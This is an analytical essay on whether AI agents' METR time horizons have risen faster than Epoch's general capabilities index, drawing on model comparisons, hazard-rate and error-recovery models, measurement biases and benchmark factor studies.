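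Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the general index rose 3.8 points for each doubling of the time horizon. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the index rose 13.2 points and the horizon doubled 3.7 times, which is 3.6 points per doubling. A growing agentic residual would lower this ratio, but the drop from 3.8 to 3.6 is tiny, and the uncertainty in GPT-4's index value alone could put the earlier figure anywhere from 2.9 to 5.1. The ratio varies even more across individual steps, because some cover only three or five index points.

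The wide horizon intervals in the table partly overstate the uncertainty in comparisons between models. METR calculates them by estimating how much each horizon might change with a different sample of tasks. The models attempted largely the same tasks, so an easy sample would raise all their horizons, and much of the error would cancel in the ratio between two models' horizons. Errors in the human timings also partly cancel. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The gap between a model with the smallest increase and one with the largest would change by only 0.2 doublings.

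Two other features of the data could hide a real surplus. METR's time horizon is itself one of the dozens of benchmarks in the index, which pulls the two measures slightly together. (The index accepts only scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch must convert a horizon in minutes before including it.)

Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026) finds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models than two-minute tasks, so the doublings in that range were easier to gain than later ones.

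### Models with the same index value

Comparing models with equal general capability avoids the need to convert between index points and time horizons. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are the closest match in the table, with index values of 149.97 and 150.00. Opus 4.5 came out three and a half months later, and its time horizon is one and a half times as long. At four index points per doubling of the time horizon, that advantage is equivalent to a little over two index points.

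The size of the advantage again depends on the tasks. On METR's old task collection, the newer model's horizon was 289 minutes, more than twice the older model's 138. The two matched models also come from different developers. Anthropic's models usually do better on software than their general scores predict, which would favour Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks even if nothing had changed over time.

METR's older estimates include another close match, between OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which all have index values between 146.9 and 147.1. They came out in April, July and September 2025, and their horizons were 94, 109 and 122 minutes respectively. Horizons rose with release date while general capability stayed about the same, as they would if the residual were growing. But the newest model is again a Claude, and its interval, from 59 to 252 minutes, includes the other two estimates.

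Comparing two Claude models avoids the problem of comparing across developers. Claude Sonnet 4 came out three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored only half a point higher on the index (142.3 against 141.8). Its horizon on the old tasks was 75 minutes against 56, a gain of 0.4 doublings, where the expected gain from half a point is about 0.1. The intervals are wide here too, at 38 to 132 minutes for Sonnet 4 and 28 to 94 for 3.7 Sonnet.

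The comparison for the period before reasoning models is between two versions of GPT-4, from March and November 2023. They have nearly the same index values (126.2 and 126.0) and nearly the same horizons on METR's new tasks (3.5 and 3.6 minutes). On the old tasks, however, the later version's horizon was 8.5 minutes, compared with 5.4 for the earlier one. That gap is as large as any of the 2025 gaps except the one between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

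The newer model has the longer time horizon in all of these comparisons. This is weak evidence that time horizons have risen faster than the general index, because each gap is within the margin of error and the models in each pair are only months apart. No pair includes a model from before the change in 2024 and an equally capable one from well after it.

### Predicting horizons from benchmark scores

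If general capability fully determined time horizons, an analyst could predict a new model's horizon from its other scores. A forum post from February 2026 tried this for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex before METR had published results for either. Its author added four harder benchmarks to Epoch's index because some recent models had few other scores, which resulted in an index of ten benchmarks of agent work or difficult reasoning. The author then fitted a line relating index values to the logarithm of METR's horizon for eight models released in 2025 after o3, weighting the more capable models more heavily.

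The line passed very close to the measured horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Anthropic's models tended to fall slightly below it, while several of OpenAI's were above it. This is the reverse of the result for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on Epoch's index, probably because an index made up largely of agent benchmarks already reflects Claude models' strength in agent work, so less of that strength appears as a residual.

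The method at first predicted a much longer horizon for Opus 4.6 than for GPT-5.3 Codex, mainly because Opus 4.6 had a very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores on many benchmarks, and the author refitted the index. The new scores made ARC-AGI-2 appear easier than before and SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, appear harder. This put GPT-5.3 Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither model's own scores had changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro led both with a predicted horizon of 11 hours.

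A new model usually has only a handful of scores, often ones its developer chose to publish, so its residual can change sign when the next model arrives. For this reason, the author discounted the high prediction for Opus 4.6 and guessed 8.7 hours. METR later estimated about 12 hours, which is nearly half a doubling above the guess, but the interval around that estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours and easily includes the guess.

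Other writers extend the conversion well beyond the range METR has measured. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons derived from the ECI with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At 80% reliability, the derived horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a strong reason not to read a converted index value as the length of real projects that an AI can complete. It is a weaker test of the conversion itself, because internal research is much messier than METR's tasks, and a conversion that correctly predicts METR's results could still give horizons that are far too long for internal research.

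### The past year

General capability may have accelerated again since late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this using AECI, Anthropic's own capabilities index. Its central estimate, as summarized in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times.

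The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and the index covers only one company's models. The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. METR's graph shows a recent trend of 29 points a year, and *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the graph in several ways. One version has a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. This version matches the data quite well, and if it is right, the lasting speed-up is smaller than METR's central estimate. Still, Epoch's public index moved in the same direction when Fable 5.2 scored six points above trend.

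Time horizons show no second acceleration of this kind. If horizons had kept up with a doubling in the pace of general progress, their doubling time should have fallen from around 100 days to around 50. METR's estimate in November was 110 days. A trend fitted over a longer period could hide a recent change, but on the published figures, horizons have not risen faster than the general index over the past year and may have risen more slowly.

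The measured levels suggest the same thing. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and the best public model in METR's November update had a horizon of 27 hours, a gain of only 1.2 doublings. Over the same months, the record on Epoch's index rose from 156 to 174. At four points per doubling, the horizon should have doubled about 4.5 times.

Differences between the two sets of tasks could explain much of this shortfall. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it used for Opus 4.6, and the November tasks are harder as well as longer, so a given model might have a shorter horizon on them. But even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the gain by November would be 2.3 doublings, about half the gain predicted from the index.

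## Could general capability alone make time horizons rise faster?

General capability alone can make time horizons grow very quickly when measured in hours, because small gains in reliability compound over a long task. Measured in doublings, though, they keep pace with the general index, so this growth leaves no growing residual. Quirks in METR's measurements could still create or hide a residual, but most known quirks affect the level of time horizons more than their growth.

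### How small gains compound

Suppose that a task has n steps, that an agent gets each step right with probability p, and that one mistake ruins the task. The agent's chance of finishing is then pⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives the 50% horizon, measured in steps:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has a horizon of about 69 steps. At 99.5% the horizon is about 138 steps, and at 99.75% it is about 277. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon each time, although the gain on a single-step test shrinks from half a percentage point to a quarter. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives this relation and argues that short-task benchmarks can therefore give a false impression that progress is slowing.

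For small error rates, H is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate. If each point of general capability, C, cuts the error rate by the same percentage, the error rate is proportional to e^(−aC) for some constant a, and

ln H ≈ aC + constant

The logarithm of the horizon then rises linearly with general capability, so ten more index points produce the same number of doublings whether the horizon starts at ten minutes or ten hours.

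The ECI formula implies this pattern of errors. A model whose capability, C, is far above a benchmark's difficulty, D, misses about e^(−α[C − D]) of the questions, a share that falls exponentially as C rises. If the steps of an agent task behaved like questions on a benchmark with slope α, the horizon would double every (ln 2)/α points. That is 8.7 points at WeirdML's slope of 0.08 and 3.3 at ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21. The measured figure of roughly four points per doubling lies between them, so it doesn't require a special ability for long tasks. This is only a loose check, since the two slopes imply very different doubling rates and real steps may not resemble benchmark questions.

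The line bends at very low reliability. When p is 50%, an extra point of capability adds 72% as much to the logarithm of the horizon as it does for a highly reliable agent. When p is 90%, the figure is already 95%, though the horizon is still under seven steps. Compounding could therefore have slightly accelerated the growth of horizons among very weak agents, but hardly at all among those of 2025.

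The residual grows only if the error rate on agent tasks starts falling faster per point of general capability. The time horizon doubles every four points if each point removes 16% of errors, and every three points if each removes 21%. In this model, a separate and accelerating long-task ability would appear as a change like the one from 16% to 21%.

### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to METR's data, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. Ord proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute's worth of work is the same however much of the task the agent has completed. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, and an agent's 50% horizon would be its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance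 of completing a two-day task.

On this hypothesis, a model's hazard rate alone determines all its time horizons. Halving the hazard rate doubles both the 50% and 80% horizons, so both should grow at the same pace. In METR's original data, they grew at nearly the same pace, doubling every 212 and 213 days respectively.

The constant hazard rate hypothesis also predicts that an 80% horizon is 0.32 times, or about a third, as long as a 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. However, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were one sixth to one quarter as long as 50% horizons, so agents failed short tasks more often than Ord's curve predicts.

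Ord judged by eye that the constant-hazard curve, which has one adjustable number per model, fitted about as well overall as METR's, which has two. He called the evidence suggestive. People did not follow the constant-hazard curve. They had about a 50% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half, which at a constant hazard rate implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better than models at repairing earlier mistakes. But a group of people with different abilities would produce similar results even if each person had a constant hazard rate.

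### An experiment with countable steps

Human minutes are only a stand-in for steps, so Sinha and colleagues built a task in which they could count the steps. They give the model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, so a wrong total means the model carried out its instructions incorrectly.

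The researchers first gave one word per turn to open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without written reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. If its accuracy had stayed constant, its error rate would have had to be at least 4.5% per turn from the start, so it must have become less accurate as it went on.

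To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of mistakes. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. They made more new mistakes when the history contained more mistakes. Increasing model size did not fix this problem, which the researchers call self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

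This result suggests one way agent scores could rise faster than general capability. A model answering a single exam question has no earlier answers to mislead it, so removing self-conditioning should help more on long tasks than on short questions. If so, reasoning models would have caused a one-time rise in time horizons relative to the general index.

Time horizons show no clear sign of a one-off boost relative to general capability. The general index rose 3.8 points per doubling of the time horizon between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a period that includes the arrival of reasoning models, and 3.6 points per doubling afterwards. A one-off boost in the earlier period should have made the first figure noticeably lower than the second, but GPT-4's index value is uncertain enough to hide a moderate boost.

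Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps leading models could execute in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 executed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 executed 432, Grok 4 executed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro executed 120. If each model's error rate is constant, these results correspond to about one mistake in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude Sonnet 4. An ordinary test with a few hundred short questions would be too small to distinguish those two error rates.

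General capability predicts these step counts poorly. GPT-5 scores only three points above Grok 4 on the general index, which should correspond to less than one doubling in steps, but it executed 5.7 times as many, or 2.5 doublings. Claude Sonnet 4 executed more steps than Grok 4 although it scores almost five points lower on the index. The ability to carry out many simple steps therefore varies separately from general capability, at least among these four models.

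METR's time horizons do not show the same differences. On its original tasks, GPT-5's horizon was about 25% longer than Grok 4's, and Grok 4's was longer than Claude Sonnet 4's. One likely reason is that METR's agents have a command line and can write short programs to do repetitive work. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for real long tasks.

### Recovering from mistakes

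An agent that notices an error can often go back and fix it. If it repairs a share r of its errors and makes errors at a rate ε, the horizon becomes

H ≈ 0.69 / (ε[1 − r])

With an error rate of 1%, repairing half of all errors doubles the horizon from 69 steps to 138, and repairing nine in ten raises it to about 690. Short questions hardly test error recovery, so better recovery is an obvious candidate to explain growth that the general index misses. But if the share of unrepaired errors falls by a constant percentage with each point of general capability, the logarithm of the horizon still rises in a straight line with general capability, only more steeply. Recovery produces a growing residual only if it starts to improve faster relative to general capability.

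In 2025, Kwa and colleagues read a few dozen transcripts of failed runs and saw signs that newer models recover better from mistakes. The newer models adapted to their mistakes much more often than a GPT-4 version from November 2023, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed. The sample is small, and it does not show whether recovery improved faster than other abilities.

Hamilton (2026) looked for evidence of recovery in METR's success rates, using a curve that lets the hazard rate change during a task:

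probability of success = exp(−[t/s]^κ)

Here t is the task's length in human time, s sets the overall scale, and κ sets the shape. A κ of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard rate, and a κ below 1 gives a hazard rate that falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. On this reading, agents become less likely to fail once they get through the early part of a task, and the effect is stronger for people. The new curve fitted better than METR's for seven models and worse for seven others.

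The result persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). But Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that a success curve of this kind cannot show whether the hazard rate falls within a task. Suppose the risk of failure stays constant within each task, and at every task length it is 1% per minute for half of the tasks and 10% for the other half. The average risk still appears to fall from 5.5% per minute at the start to about 1% after an hour, because almost all the runs that survive an hour are on the easier tasks. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

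Zhao avoided the problem by using repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard rate is constant, two successful runs of a 30-minute task are as likely as one successful run of a 60-minute task with the same hazard rate, since both require 60 minutes without a failure. The curve for two successes in a row should therefore lie one doubling of task length to the left of the curve for one success. The shift should be larger if the hazard rate falls during a task and smaller if it rises.

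The median shift for frontier models was 0.39 doublings in METR's original data and 0.52 in its newer data. No model's uncertainty interval lay entirely above one in the main analyses, so Zhao found no evidence that hazard rates fall. In the original data, the intervals for all five frontier models lay entirely below one. This held even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, since runs launched together might fail for a shared reason, such as a faulty server. The newer data are less clear. When Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten frontier models had an interval entirely below one.

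A shift below one could mean that errors accumulate as a task proceeds, as they did in the running-sum experiment. Or difficulty for an AI may rise faster than human working time, so that a two-hour task is more than twice as hard as a one-hour task. METR's David Rein gives an example that would fit this second explanation in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview from September 2025. In one of the longest tasks, the agent must break a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, which Rein says takes more expertise and fewer successive actions than other long tasks. Zhao's data can't distinguish between the two explanations. Doing so would require testing agents on longer and shorter versions of the same task.

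The dispute over κ matters less for the residual if κ stays the same from one model to the next, because each halving of the hazard rate then adds the same number of doublings to the horizon. Halving the hazard rate at every point in a task multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/κ), which is 2 when κ is 1 and about 3.2 when κ is 0.6. Ord noted that κ has stayed at about 0.6 as models improved, and that nearly all the progress came from a lower hazard rate throughout the task.

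METR's comparison of curves supports the same conclusion. The curves that best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks had the same slope for every model and differed only in horizon. This is evidence against a long-task ability that mainly improves results on the longest tasks, since such an ability would make newer models' curves flatter. It doesn't show that horizons follow general capability, because the horizon could itself measure a separate agent ability.

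### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR assumes in its curve that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. In their simpler model, the odds of success depend on a smooth curve of human time, called a spline, which can be steep in some places and flat in others but never goes down. METR had tried a separate spline for each AI without improving its predictions. Nguyen and Fithian used one spline for all the AIs, so every AI's results helped determine its shape.

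Their fuller model gives each task its own hidden difficulty:

log-odds of success = ability − β × difficulty

difficulty = spline(log human time) + effect of the task family + effect of the individual task

An individual task can therefore be harder or easier than its length suggests. The model also accounts for agreement between repeated runs. When one AI attempted the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

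Nguyen and Fithian tested both models by leaving out a fifth of the task families at a time and predicting the missing results. Both models beat the best existing version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement was for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

The spline is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. By this measure, raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

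The best models crossed this stretch between 2023 and early 2025. GPT-4's horizon of about 3.5 minutes is near the lower end, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes is beyond the upper end. Nguyen and Fithian use GPT-4o, from 2024, to show how METR's straight line misses the flat part. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled 4.1 times, and 3.1 of those doublings were below 30 minutes. At first sight, three quarters of the gain could have required little increase in general capability.

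The real effect on METR's published trend is probably close to zero. Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model gives each AI an ability score based on its results on all the tasks. After a linear rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The typical difference between the two is about 6% of the spread in log horizons among the AIs, or a quarter of a doubling if that spread is around four doublings.

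The match is so close because METR's method also uses every task to rate a model, including those far from its horizon. Its published figures therefore behave like a measure of overall ability expressed in minutes. A published rise from 3.5 to 30 minutes reflects about as much improvement as a rise from 30 minutes to a little over four hours. Tasks of 4 and 15 minutes are about equally hard for an AI, so the flat stretch makes the minutes misleading, but it barely changes how fast the published figures grow.

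The general index supports this conclusion. It rose 15.6 points from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the 3.1 time-horizon doublings below 30 minutes had come with almost no rise in the index, the one remaining doubling would have accounted for nearly all of those points, more than four times the rise per later doubling. In the published figures, the index rose by about the same amount per doubling inside and outside the flat stretch.

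Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons pass through the flat stretch quickly and then rise more slowly for the same gain in ability. If they replaced METR's published horizons, time horizons would seem to fall relative to the general index after early 2025, which could hide a real agentic surplus. The published horizons are therefore safer for measuring a residual trend, even though the corrected ones better estimate the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time.

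### Errors in the human times

The doubling time changed by less than 10% when ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human times. These errors come from failed human attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and tasks whose length METR estimated because nobody had completed them. Allowing for these errors made the intervals around the horizons 14% wider.

Changing a 110-day doubling time by 10% gives 99 or 121 days, which is 3.7 or 3.0 doublings a year. At four index points per doubling, that differs from the central estimate by 1 to 1.5 points a year, while the general index rises by about 14. Errors in the human times could hide or falsely create a small residual trend, but not a large one.

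Random errors in task lengths affect the time horizons of the newest models most. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. A task can rank among the longest partly because its recorded time is too high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than they appear. This inflates the horizons of the models that can do them.

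METR tried to measure this effect by adding more noise to the task lengths and extrapolating the change in horizons back to zero noise. This lowered the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though anything from no reduction to 60% was plausible. Zhao notes that this technique overcorrects if the true times scatter around the recorded ones rather than the reverse. As a simpler check, METR capped all task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

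A 30% reduction is half a doubling, which is small compared with the nearly eight doublings from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6 but larger compared with the fewer than four from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. If the reduction applied only to Opus 4.6, the later period would have half a doubling less, and each doubling would correspond to a little over four index points instead of 3.6. The number of index points per doubling would then rise slightly from 3.8 instead of falling to 3.6, and that fall is the only hint of a growing residual in that comparison.

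The bias that ErnestScribbler could not test works in the opposite direction. If more capable people did the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and true horizons have grown faster than the published ones.

A further problem is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as Jonas Moss discusses in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length. Averaged over all tasks of that length, an agent's 80% horizon is about ten times shorter, because hard tasks lower it more than easy ones raise it. Moss finds that this lowers the whole trend but changes forecasts by at most about a year. An 80% horizon is therefore a poor guide to an agent's reliability, but the error largely cancels out in comparisons between successive models.

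### The top of the task collection

Horizon estimates become unreliable when few tasks are hard enough to make a model fail. METR's collection has no task longer than 30 hours, so if a model completes most of the long tasks, there is little evidence about the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. Horizons above about 16 hours on these tasks therefore mean little. The shortage of tasks began to matter at much shorter horizons. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 forum post by the user shash42, the horizons that mattered in 2025 were between one and four hours, a range for which METR then had only 14 tasks.

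For models with the longest time horizons, results on easy tasks can change the estimate as much as results on hard ones. As an experiment, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few careless failures on short tasks make it shallower and push its midpoint towards longer tasks. METR (2026) had warned of the reverse effect in January, that better results on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

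A few tasks can also change the estimate considerably. Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, from just under 12 hours to about seven, when the public tasks (roughly 15% of the total) are excluded. Most other models' horizons change by only 5% to 10%. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. Opus 4.6 also does well on other problems that involve optimizing a measurable result, so its horizon may reflect a particular strength that suits several of METR's longest tasks.

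Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which spans 3.6 doublings. At four index points per doubling, that is about 15 points, or roughly a year's growth in the general index. A single estimate this uncertain could not show a residual of two or three points, which is the size of the gaps between closely matched models in 2025.

The harder tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 give the best models more chances to fail. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that for tasks longer than those METR has covered so far, difficulty could again level off or rise more steeply with task length. If it levelled off, an ordinary gain in general capability could produce a sudden jump in measured time horizons.

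## Do agent benchmarks form a dimension of their own, and is it rising?

Agent benchmarks form at most a weak dimension of their own, and no factor study shows it rising relative to general capability. Two analyses find a second factor behind benchmark scores, with mostly Claude models at one end. Several agent benchmarks fall at the Claude end in one analysis, but several others fall at the opposite end in the other. The best hint of a rise comes from a statistical model that estimates agentic ability separately, but its assumptions could account for part of that rise.

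### How well agent tests fit the general factor

METR's time horizons come from a single collection of tasks. Factor studies can draw on many agent benchmarks and test whether a model that scores higher on one than its general capability predicts also does so on the others. If so, agent benchmarks share a factor separate from general capability.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analyzes 156 models on ten benchmarks, two of which are agent benchmarks. One factor accounts for 75% of the variation. The square of a benchmark's loading is the share of its variation that the factor explains, so the unexplained share can be calculated from the published loadings.

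| Benchmark | What it tests | Loading | Variation left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.943 | 11% |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 0.926 | 14% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.922 | 15% |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 0.875 | 23% |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.870 | 24% |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 0.861 | 26% |
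| Terminal-Bench | Agent work in a command line | 0.834 | 30% |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 0.825 | 32% |
| τ-Bench | Agent work in customer service | 0.818 | 33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 0.768 | 41% |

The two agent tests have about as much unexplained variance as MMLU-Pro, and less than Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers' parallel analysis, which compares each factor with what random data of the same shape would produce, supported a single factor.

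Two agent tests are too few to reveal an agent factor. The general factor alone implies a correlation of 0.68 between Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench (the product of their loadings on it). A shared agent skill would raise the actual correlation above 0.68, but this is only one of the 45 correlations in the data, so a moderate excess would be hard to notice.

*APTBench* (2025) offers contrary evidence. It reports that models' scores on three general tests, including MMLU and the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K, are poor predictors of their scores on agent benchmarks. A few models, such as Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.5, did well on every type of agent benchmark, which the paper takes as a sign of a universal "agentic ability". But the general tests may have predicted poorly only because they had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. Scores on them had converged, while scores on SWE-bench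 Verified, an agent test of fixing software bugs, ranged from about 20% to over 60%.

Harder general tests predict much better. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. From a model's scores on five tests, they could predict the rest with a median error of 3.93 percentage points. The five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, the programming contest site Codeforces and the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1, none of which is an agent benchmark. One reason to expect this, given in *PACE* (2026), is that fixing software bugs requires planning, writing code and checking it, all of which cheaper non-agent tests already measure.

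Zeng and Papailiopoulos also predicted the scores of 27 newer models, using only data from before each model's release plus five of that model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 points. If agent scores had diverged sharply from other scores, predictions based on older models should have had large errors on agent benchmarks. However, the median covers all benchmarks, so it could be low even if the errors on agent benchmarks were large.

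These errors are also large enough to hide a residual of the size in question. Where the ECI curve is steepest, 4.83 percentage points correspond to about one ECI point on ARC-AGI and about 2.4 on WeirdML.

### The Claude component

Greg Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI examined what remains after the general component. It included only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. If a model had scores at several reasoning settings, Burnham used the highest, and filled each missing score with an average from the five most similar models, giving closer matches more weight. The averaging used a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

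Burnham compared the components after the general one with components from random data, and only the next one came close to standing out. These are its heaviest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Agent work in a simulated office | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Agent work on a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Agent work on a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Agent work in a factory-building game | 0.33 |
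| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Visual reasoning | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

The squared weights of a component add up to 1, so the four agent benchmarks make up 54% of this component, the two vision tests 20% and the mathematics test 7%. Burnham first read it as skill at agent tasks combined with weakness in vision and mathematics. A colleague recognized it as a description of Claude. The five highest-scoring models on it are all Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI.

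Ho and colleagues describe the same component as strong coding with poor vision and mathematics, and suggest extending their method to several abilities. But SWE-bench Verified and GSO-Bench, two agent tests of software work, are not among the component's most heavily weighted benchmarks, and instead have substantial weights in the general component (0.23 and 0.22). In this data, Claude models differ from others mainly in operating computers and working in simulated workplaces.

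The analysis cannot show whether agent benchmarks measure a shared ability or Claude models are just good at several of them. If one developer's models are strong on desktop tasks and weak on video, the two traits will appear in one component even if they are unrelated. Repeating the analysis without the Claude models would help separate these explanations. If the agent benchmarks still varied together, the case for an agent dimension would be much stronger.

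The model rankings show no sign of a rise over time. The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June and October 2024, rank above three Claude models from 2025. GPT-5, from August 2025, is first on the list of lowest scorers, followed by models up to a year older. The rankings are only weak evidence against a trend, because principal component analysis removes any steady rise.

### Agent benchmarks on opposite sides

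Zeng and Papailiopoulos also found that two factors predicted hidden scores better than one or three. Their general factor depends about equally on all 133 benchmarks. Two of the five benchmarks with the highest loadings on it test tool use or software work: BFCL v3 (calling software functions) and SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs).

Four of the five models at the top of the other factor are again Claudes, and the fifth is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. But the benchmarks at the Claude end test coding and finding information in long documents. Two web research tests, BrowseComp-ZH and xbench-DeepSearch, are at the opposite end, along with CyberGym, which tests finding security flaws, and two mathematics competitions. If there were a single agent dimension, these three agent tests would be on the same side as Claude's other agent strengths.

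This factor may partly reflect the age of the tests. Its Claude end includes older coding tests such as MBPP+, and its other end includes two mathematics competitions from 2026. Scores fill only 23.3% of the matrix, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos estimated the rest with a method that assumes two factors, so the details may be unreliable.

*Messier* (2026) analyzes only agent benchmarks. When the benchmarks are combined into five groups, one component explains 54.8% of the variation across 55 models, and it takes three components to explain 80%. For individual benchmarks, the leading component explains only 25.0% to 33.5%, depending on the minimum number of models each benchmark had to cover.

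Missing data exaggerates the disagreement between individual benchmarks. When a model had no score on a benchmark, the researchers gave it the average rank. Suppose two benchmarks agree perfectly but each has scores for a random half of the models. Only a quarter of the models have both scores, and filling the gaps with averages lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. The grouped figure of 54.8% is probably more reliable, because groups leave fewer gaps to fill. But even that component includes general capability, so any part specific to agent work must be smaller.

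Agent benchmarks may also disagree because testers run them differently. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which describes a project to convert benchmarks to a common format, reports that small changes in prompts, tools or scoring programs can shift a score by several points. The project also has a middle category between agent and non-agent tests, mostly coding tests written for a single answer. A model scores differently on these tests if it can run its code and try again. Whether such a test counts as an agent benchmark therefore depends on the setup, which also affects any agent factor that includes the test.

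### One ability or many

The general factor has a "deep" explanation (one underlying ability) and a "contingent" one (many abilities that developers pay for separately), and Burnham finds examples of both in the history of AI. Early language models fit the deep explanation, since they learned to predict text from the web and then beat specialized programs at many language tasks. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, fits the contingent one because it was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else.

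Burnham leaned slightly more towards the contingent explanation because of the Claude component. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, but its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. If a single ability determined performance on all tasks, that much progress on agentic work should have carried over to mathematics.

Burnham does not consider this strong evidence. Developers also spend heavily on specialized training data, such as practice tasks for particular industries. That spending may be better evidence, because they would need less of this data if skills transferred freely. But they might buy it even if training on one task also helped with many others.

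A better test would use a benchmark of an unusual skill that developers had not trained models for. If scores on it still followed the general factor, that would favour the deep explanation. But outsiders do not know what is in the training data, so they cannot tell which skills are unusual for a model. Burnham also suspects that benchmarks on which the best models fail attract more attention, which would make failures to generalize look more common than they are.

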